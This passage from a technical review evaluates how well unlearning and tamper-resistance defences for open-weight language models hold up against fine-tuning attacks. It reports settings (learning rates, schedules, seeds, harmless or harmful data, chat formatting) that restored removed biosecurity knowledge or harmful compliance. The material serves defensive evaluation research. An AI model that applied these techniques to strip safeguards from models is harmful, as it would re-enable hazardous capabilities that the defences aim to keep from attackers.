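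The effectiveness check suits deliberate relearning better than benign fine-tuning. In the sweep over datasets, training on retain data alone fell below the cut-off, with FRP rising from 0.062 to 0.099 and RMU from 0.035 to 0.039. These small changes are the relevant result for a user who trains on harmless data. A test of benign fine-tuning should instead check whether the model learned the user's new task.

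A tester also shouldn't use the check to rule out settings when looking for a defended model's worst case. SpecDef changes which learning rates are useful, so a rate that has no effect on an ordinary model might still work against a defended one.

### Average and worst case

For biosecurity, TAR's published accuracy was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them, compared with 70.5% for the original model. Suppose a share $p$ of the attacks restored all the original accuracy and the rest restored none. The average would then be

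$$28.1 + p\,(70.5-28.1)=35.2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{7.1}{42.4}\approx0.17.$$

About one attack in six would succeed completely. An attacker who tried six configurations at random would have about a 67% chance of finding one that works, rising to 84% with ten. This distribution is hypothetical, but the average alone can't distinguish it from one in which every attack restored about seven points.

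The average also depends on which runs the tester includes. Adding 26 attacks that restore nothing would lower TAR's average from 35.2% to about 31.7% without changing the model or its worst-case result.

The worst possible result may be worse than the worst one found, and a less thorough search tends to make a defence look more robust. Two defences should therefore each get a separate search with the same number of trials. Publishing the result of every run lets readers calculate the average, the worst case, and the share of runs that restored more than a chosen amount of the unlearned knowledge.

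### Measures of recovery

The choice of measure can also change how large a difference between methods appears. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on forget and retain data for one to ten epochs, using AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The last two rows below are linear interpolations between their measurements.

| Measure | Never trained on the forget set | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
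| Extraction strength after one epoch | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Extraction strength after ten epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |
| Epochs needed to reach 0.5 | not reached | 1.2 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Average over ten epochs | 0.168 | 0.809 | 0.423 | 0.361 |

A score after a fixed amount of fine-tuning is easy to compare but measures robustness at only one point in training. NPO and FRP both look robust after one epoch but have lost most of their protection after ten. However, the model that never saw the forget set has also reached a score of 0.365 by then, so much of the recovery may be new learning.

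Reporting only how much the score changes after fine-tuning can also mislead, because a model that never lost the knowledge has nothing to recover. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which lowered its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%. After fine-tuning on retain data, accuracy fell by another 2.7 points, compared with 1.2 for FRP. By that measure, adding noise would be more robust than FRP, even though it removed almost no knowledge.

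**The number of steps to a threshold** measures delay directly. FRP takes about one epoch longer than NPO to reach 0.5, which is a modest obstacle for an attacker. But the result depends on the threshold, and steps aren't comparable across batch sizes or optimisers. A model that collapses during fine-tuning may never reach the threshold and so appear perfectly robust.

**The area under the recovery curve** measures recovery over the whole fine-tuning run. Tang and Khanna fine-tuned models on 40 forget-set examples for 64 steps and calculated a normalised area from the probability of the forgotten answers. For gradient difference, CLReg lowered the area from 0.383 to 0.130. They say that CLReg slows relearning but doesn't prevent it.

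Very different curves can still have the same average. A model that scores 0.25 throughout has the same average as one that scores 0 for the first half of the run and 0.5 for the second. The area under the curve also depends on when the run stops. NPO scored only 0.068 without CLReg and 0.077 with it, which Tang and Khanna say left no room for improvement, but their test may have been too short. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used a smaller model, NPO barely changed in the first epoch but reached 0.820 after ten.

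**The worst case subject to a utility limit** best matches the problem of an attacker who wants a working model. If $K$ measures the forgotten knowledge, $U$ measures general ability and $u$ is the lowest acceptable value of $U$, the measure is

$$\max_{C\in Q} K(A(\theta,C))\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(A(\theta,C))\ge u.$$

The utility limit stops wrecked models from counting as successful attacks, but it can favour a defence that has already damaged the model. Across the learning rates Chen and colleagues tried with AdamW for one epoch, FRP's worst extraction strength is 0.207 if utility must be at least 0.45. Raising the limit to 0.48 excludes that run and lowers FRP's worst case to 0.178. The higher limit doesn't change the worst cases for RMU and NPO, because the runs that restored the most left utility at 0.55 or more.

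Comparing models that have equal utility before fine-tuning avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues matched the utility of RMU and FRP models by varying the strength of each method. At matched utility, RMU's extraction strength rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much as FRP's, so FRP's advantage doesn't come only from damaging the model more.

None of these measures shows whether ordinary users can still adapt the model. A model that breaks under any fine-tuning never relearns the forgotten material, and every attack on it fails the utility limit. The tester therefore also has to fine-tune the protected and original models on several harmless tasks and compare what they learn. The tester should search for good settings separately for the protected model, because a user whose first run failed would probably try another learning rate.

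### What one fixed budget can show

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, test relearning under a single configuration and say so. TRIAGE itself is a way of classifying what unlearning did to a model's weights. For a collection of text $\mathcal C$, it computes the average squared gradient of each weight it examines and collects these values in a vector $F$. It then measures how much unlearning changed that vector:

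$$\Delta(\mathcal C)=\frac{\|F_{\text{original}}(\mathcal C)-F_{\text{unlearned}}(\mathcal C)\|}{\|F_{\text{original}}(\mathcal C)\|}.$$

TRIAGE calculates this shift for forget text, for closely related text that the model should keep, and for general text. If all three shifts are below 1.5%, it classes the unlearning as a "no-op", meaning it changed almost nothing. If general text shifts about as much as the other two, it classes the unlearning as "globally destructive". Two further classes depend on whether the forget text or the related text shifted more.

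The relearning attack trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter for five passes over 50 forget-set documents (about 65 steps at a batch size of 4), using AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 69.8% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning. General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU subjects outside biology and computer security. The ATU method barely changed this model, and DPO is the preference-training method that NPO adapts.

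| Method | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after relearning | General knowledge, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 69.8 | 70.5 | 66.5 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 | 65.7 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 |
| SimNPO | 50.2 | 69.7 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9 | 68.7 | 64.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 28.7 |

This is strong evidence that DPO, NPO, SimNPO and both forms of RMU are fragile here, because one successful configuration is enough to disprove robustness. A failed attack would have been much weaker evidence that they are robust. The attack trains the same layers as most of the unlearning methods, with the same kind of adapter, so it doesn't test full-parameter fine-tuning.

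Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more accuracy, and claim only to rank the models at this attack budget. Even that ranking is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack restored at least 97% of the lost biology accuracy in all five models. DPO regained 6 points and adaptive RMU regained 42, but both returned almost to the original accuracy, so the gains mostly reflect how much each model had lost in unlearning. A shorter attack, or a plot of accuracy over the 65 steps, might have revealed differences in robustness.

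The same problem affects the link they draw between TRIAGE's measurements and relearning. Among the eight models that hadn't collapsed, the shift on forget text correlated at 0.76 with the accuracy regained. They take this as a sign that the shift provides information that accuracy before relearning doesn't. But the accuracy each of these models lost in unlearning, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, predicts the accuracy it regained to within one percentage point.

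The model unlearned with gradient ascent regained nothing because it had collapsed, as its general knowledge score shows. Collapse isn't always permanent, though. After gradient ascent made Zephyr-7B collapse, the same attack restored about 17 points, more than half of what the model had lost.

On Qwen3-32B, adaptive RMU regained 6 points and no other method regained more than 0.3. Ten of the eleven attacked models had never forgotten the biology material and scored slightly higher on it after unlearning than before, so the small recoveries don't show that unlearning lasts longer in larger models.

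### What a claim should report

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Training configurations | Every simulated setting, and any combinations left out |
| Held-out configurations | Which optimisers, tuning methods and datasets the developers used in neither training nor development |
| Range | Results inside and outside the training range, given separately |
| Effectiveness | What each run does to an ordinarily unlearned model and to the original one |
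| Search | The number of configurations tried on each model, and the limit on compute |
| Spread | The result of every run, with the worst one repeated on fresh seeds |
| Repeats | The number of separate unlearning runs and of fine-tuning runs |
| Recovery | Curves for forgotten knowledge and general ability, starting before fine-tuning, with a never-trained model for comparison where possible |
| Benign use | How well the protected and original models learn new tasks |

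## What independent tests found

Most published results for a defence come from the team that designed it. Since 2024, other researchers have repeated some of those tests and run harder ones. The defences usually did worse, although some of the testers were promoting their own methods.

### Repeating the original attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and RepNoise using models their developers had released. The TAR model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its biosecurity knowledge removed. RepNoise, introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024), protects the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat by pushing the model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise, much as RMU does on forget-set text. Both defences date from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the mistakes behind them could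 affect any test of robustness.

RepNoise's original code always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the code, data and settings, shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

The independent testers also ran three of TAR's original attacks five times each, for 1,000 steps per run. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two failed completely and the third raised WMDP accuracy to about 45%. In the new tests, each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the original model's accuracy, in at least one run. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had reported their results accurately but had tested too few runs to see how much the results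 varied. The best of five runs shows what an attacker can achieve with repeated attempts, but a typical run may raise accuracy much less.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this variation and attributed their own steadier results to the error with random seeds. Their published abstract now claims resistance for only "hundreds of steps", down from the claim of up to 5,000 steps that Qi and colleagues cite.

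*Representation Noising*, the paper that introduced RepNoise, had already reported that the method was sensitive to the random seed. In an appendix, the defence withstood three epochs at a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$ with one seed, but failed within one epoch at the same rate with another. The main text omits averages over seeds because of this sensitivity.

Nguyen and colleagues found similar instability when they compared RepNoise with BECON, their own method. The table gives a score for harmful answers after fine-tuning, and lower is better.

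| Seed | RepNoise, 20 epochs | BECON, 20 epochs | RepNoise, rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ | BECON, rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.7 | 27.5 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| Second | 44.4 | 24.6 | 46.2 | 33.1 |
| Third | 36.9 | 24.6 | 42.2 | 32.9 |

RepNoise beats BECON in both comparisons with the first seed and loses both with each of the other seeds. However, Nguyen and colleagues repeated only the two settings in which RepNoise had beaten BECON. RepNoise's lead was probably due in part to luck, so it was likely to shrink with new seeds. The comparison is therefore better evidence that RepNoise is unstable than that BECON is the stronger defence.

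### New training code, schedules and data

Qi and colleagues next replaced the developers' training code with Hugging Face's standard fine-tuning program, keeping the learning rates, datasets and other listed settings the same. Attacks on both defences became more consistent, and RepNoise's model ended up as harmful as the unprotected one. The two programs differ slightly in which tokens count towards the loss, so two runs with the same listed settings can still train the model differently.

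TAR was also sensitive to the learning-rate schedule. The attack succeeded much more reliably when the learning rate rose gradually over a longer warm-up and then declined gradually. Qi and colleagues found that TAR's model had extremely large gradients in the first few steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model before it could relearn anything, and that the gentler start avoided this. They changed the warm-up and the decline together, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

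The large initial gradients suggest that the released model still had some of the early damage that a little fine-tuning can repair. This weakness had led Tamirisa and colleagues to change TAR's outer loss.

Fine-tuning on data without the forgotten material also undid much of the protection. Fine-tuning TAR's model on its own retain set restored most of its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues conclude that the information had probably stayed in the models, since unrelated data couldn't have taught it again. This argument is strong for RepNoise, but for TAR it depends on the retain set containing no relevant biology, and an early version of that set contained a lot.

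### Hidden knowledge and hidden damage

The first released version of TAR's model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format that Llama-3 normally uses. The model replied in full sentences, so they had people or GPT-4o identify the answer it had chosen. By this measure, its accuracy was above 45%, with no change to its weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that some safeguards against fine-tuning also fail without any fine-tuning.

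TAR's developers had meanwhile discovered biology texts in their retain set that had taught the model to keep some of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. They removed these texts and released a second version, whose accuracy no longer rose in the chat format. However, the new model often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its answers to 100 such questions were much less fluent than the first version's.

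Both versions had also lost abilities that the original tests did not measure. The table shows scores from the 2024 version of Qi and colleagues' study. Higher scores are better in the first four rows and worse in the last two.

| Test | Original model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
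| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The model's MMLU score fell by about ten points, but the model lost almost all its ability to solve school mathematics problems. MMLU answers are single letters, so the test can miss a model's inability to write a coherent solution. TAR therefore did much more damage than the MMLU score suggested. This also makes its robustness results harder to interpret, since a model with this much general damage may relearn any subject slowly.

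The last two rows show that removing knowledge about biological weapons unexpectedly made the model more willing to answer other harmful requests, perhaps because the extra training weakened the effect of its earlier refusal training.

### Earlier defences at five learning rates

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* compares ten earlier defences with SpecDef, the method it proposes. The researchers gave every model the same relearning test, with three seeds at five learning rates. A run stops after 510 steps, or earlier if accuracy passes 60%.

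The table below gives the average number of steps for four of the rates. Where the average run lasted 510 steps, it instead gives the accuracy after those steps, in brackets. The filtered-data model comes from *Deep Ignorance*.

| Model | Accuracy before | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
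| RMU | 25.9% | (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | (50.6%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO + SAM | 27.5% | (45.6%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | (44.4%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered data | 40.8% | not given | not given | (47.6%) | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR's accuracy rose by less than two points in 510 steps, while the undefended model passed 60% after only 93 steps. At a rate five times higher, TAR passed 60% after about 126 steps, so testing only the lowest rate would have overstated its robustness.

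TAR might also have broken at the lowest learning rate if the run had lasted a few hundred more steps. At the second and third rates, TAR passed 60% when the learning rate times the number of steps, a rough limit on how far AdamW moves a weight, reached about 0.00063 and 0.00066. The run at the lowest rate ended at 0.00051. The same explanation does not work for RMU, which passed 60% at a product of 0.0002 at the second rate but still had not done so at 0.00051 at the lowest.

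TAR also failed at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, between the two rates in its published simulation, where the model relearned in 66 steps. Its failure therefore doesn't look like simply a failure to generalise to new learning rates. If the researchers tested a model trained with those two rates, the main difference from training was probably the data, since TAR's simulated attacks use biology texts and this attack uses multiple-choice questions. Testing TAR on both kinds of data at the same learning rate would show whether the data caused the failure.

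With TAR, relearning took about four times as many steps as with the undefended model at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, and between three and seven times as many at the two higher rates shown. Gradient difference, a much simpler method, delayed relearning about as well at rates above the lowest. Its average of 223 steps is only a rough guide, because the spread between seeds implies that one run lasted the full 510 steps while the other two averaged about 80.

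The other unlearning methods gave less protection. RMU lasted only 10 to 13 steps longer than the undefended model at the three higher rates in the table. NPO with SAM lasted longer than RMU, but SAM added at most 17 steps to ordinary NPO, which is within the variation between runs.

Training on filtered data gave the longest delay at the highest learning rate, 126 steps, and the model stayed below 60% accuracy throughout the run at $10^{-5}$. But it is a different network from Llama and probably a weaker one, so the filter may not account for all of the delay. It could also already answer many of the questions before the attack, with an accuracy of 40.8%. The result is much less favourable than the 10,000 steps of resistance its developers reported, but they fine-tuned it on texts about biological threats, not on questions in the test's format.

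Practice with this format may account for some of the relearning in every row. Even the undefended model, which had lost no knowledge, had to gain 12 points to reach the 60% target, so models must learn something new during the attack. The step counts therefore measure how quickly each model learns to do well on WMDP, which only partly reflects the return of forgotten knowledge.

The researchers conclude that every earlier defence fails once the learning rate varies. This is fair if a defence has to prevent relearning at every rate, but it ignores how much the defences delayed relearning. The researchers were proposing a replacement, so they had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of older methods. Four of them had worked on RepNoise, so their result for that method isn't independent. RepNoise passed 60% in 30 to 40 steps at all but the lowest learning rate.

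*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* also tests IMMA, an image defence by another team. After ESD was used to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 32 of 205 test images still contained it. LoRA fine-tuning raised this number to an average of 119 without IMMA and to 62 with it. IMMA prevented about two-thirds of the increase in this test, although the result varied considerably between runs.

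### Three epochs of the same attack

Tests at carefully chosen learning rates can still miss a failure if every run stops too soon. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) continued one attack for three epochs and measured the model at 21 points along the way. Researchers who study adversarial attacks use a similar check, in which they double the number of steps and see whether the attack becomes more successful.

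They applied six defences to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B:

- Vaccine trains refusals to survive small changes to the model's activations.
- VAA does the same for small changes to the weights, and gives more attention to examples that the model handles poorly.
- SAM-unlearning combines NPO with SAM, here with harmful answers as the forget set.
- Booster limits how much the model learns from one simulated step of harmful training.
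- CTRAP simulates one harmful step and trains the resulting model to give a fixed error message in ordinary conversations.
- SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with unrelated, harmless text.

The attack used LoRA to fine-tune the models on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates, for 3,375 steps. A language model then judged each fine-tuned model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

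All 72 protected models became more harmful, by 0.372 on average and by as little as 0.022. Comparison with the unprotected models is a better measure of how well the defences worked. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, none of the defences made a noticeable difference after the full attack. The six protected models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one reached 0.528.

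Some attacks also damaged the model, which an attacker would count as a partial failure. On Zephyr at the highest rate, CTRAP's harm score rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. On Qwen3, VAA's harm score peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, but its general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing gives on questions with four options. Vaccine on Llama-2, by contrast, became more harmful and also did better on the general questions.

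VAA withstood the attack on Zephyr, with a harm score of at most 0.069 at all three rates. However, the protected model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on the general questions compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. Its low harm score may therefore be partly due to its lower general ability. Zloczower and colleagues caution that a longer attack might succeed.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that this erosion is built into the defences. Each defence prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a few simulated steps, and nothing keeps later training within those limits. The results are consistent with this argument, but many of the defences hardly delayed the attack, rather than wearing down slowly. In most of the protected models, harm rose within the first epoch, after about as much training as in the unprotected model.

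The study used one dataset and one seed per run, and it repeated the same examples in the same order in each epoch, so it shows the effect of more training on those examples, not of more varied data. The researchers had also used the general questions to help choose the settings of four defences, which could make those defences look less damaging than they are. They included TAR in their survey of fifteen defences but didn't test it with the six they selected. SAM-unlearning comes closest to the methods for removing knowledge, but the study used it to suppress harmful answers, so the result doesn't show how long it would suppress knowledge of hazardous biology.

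### A separate search for each model

Attackers can choose among many settings, and the best choice may differ from one protected model to another. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for the best settings separately for each combination of model and attack. They tested 21 models with up to eight billion parameters against nine attacks. Two of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its internal representations while it runs.

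For each combination, an automatic search tried 40 configurations. It kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, by more than 10%. This is a version of the worst case subject to a utility limit. A search without this limit reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

For every model, at least one attack succeeded, producing a harm score above 0.74 on the same scale from 0 to 1. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had trained to resist attacks. TAR did best among them, with a highest harm score 0.12 below ordinary Llama's 0.88. It also had the largest drop in MMLU-Pro score, with only 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for ordinary Llama. Failure to follow the required answer format explains 0.08 of this drop, and wrong answers explain the rest.

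The utility limit is relative to each model's score before the attack, so an attacked TAR model only has to stay above about 0.16, while ordinary Llama has to stay above about 0.41. Part of TAR's advantage may therefore come from being a worse model before the attack. Using the same minimum score for all the models would show this more clearly.

Another of the five defences, CRL, did better against harmless fine-tuning than against deliberate attacks. Its average harm score after harmless fine-tuning was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for ordinary Llama, but both averaged 0.85 after the deliberate attacks. A defence can be useful to ordinary users even if it does little to hinder an attacker.

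The researchers also trained seven defences themselves on three base models, using the settings from the original papers. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered the average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

Poor settings could explain some of these failures, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned Booster and a version of TAR. They chose the settings that worked best against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Then they searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the tuned models. Booster lowered the harm score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the strong attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

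This experiment is especially relevant to methods that simulate later fine-tuning. The tuned defences withstood new configurations of the weak attack, because the search could pick different settings each time. They did not protect against an attack with more steps and a larger share of harmful data. A developer who varied the learning rate but kept the amount of harmful data small would have missed this failure.

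TamperBench's experiments measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it has unlearned anything. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so an attack only has to stop the refusals, whereas an attack on an unlearned model has to restore the knowledge. Refusals may therefore be easier to undo, and the high harm scores don't show that unlearning would fail as often. The judge also scores answers on how compliant, specific and convincing they are, so a fluent answer with invented biology could score well. This makes the measure unsuitable for testing unlearning.

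Two of the lessons still apply. Each protected model needs its own search, and testers have to measure how much a defence reduces the model's performance before any attack.

The reported maximum is the best of 40 results, so it is probably somewhat too high. One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, also worked on latent adversarial training, one of the five defences from other teams. This is unlikely to have affected the main conclusion, since that defence failed too.

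### ResAlign and ILU

None of these tests included ResAlign or ILU, so they cannot confirm or refute the claims of either method's developers. Most of them concerned language models, and the only image defence tested was IMMA.

The independent tests suggest which further tests would be most informative. For ResAlign, one such test is a much longer fine-tuning run, since *A Few Steps Further* trained for nearly seven times the 500 steps that ResAlign's developers tried. For ILU, the most obvious gap is the learning rate, because a fivefold increase turned TAR's best result into a failure.
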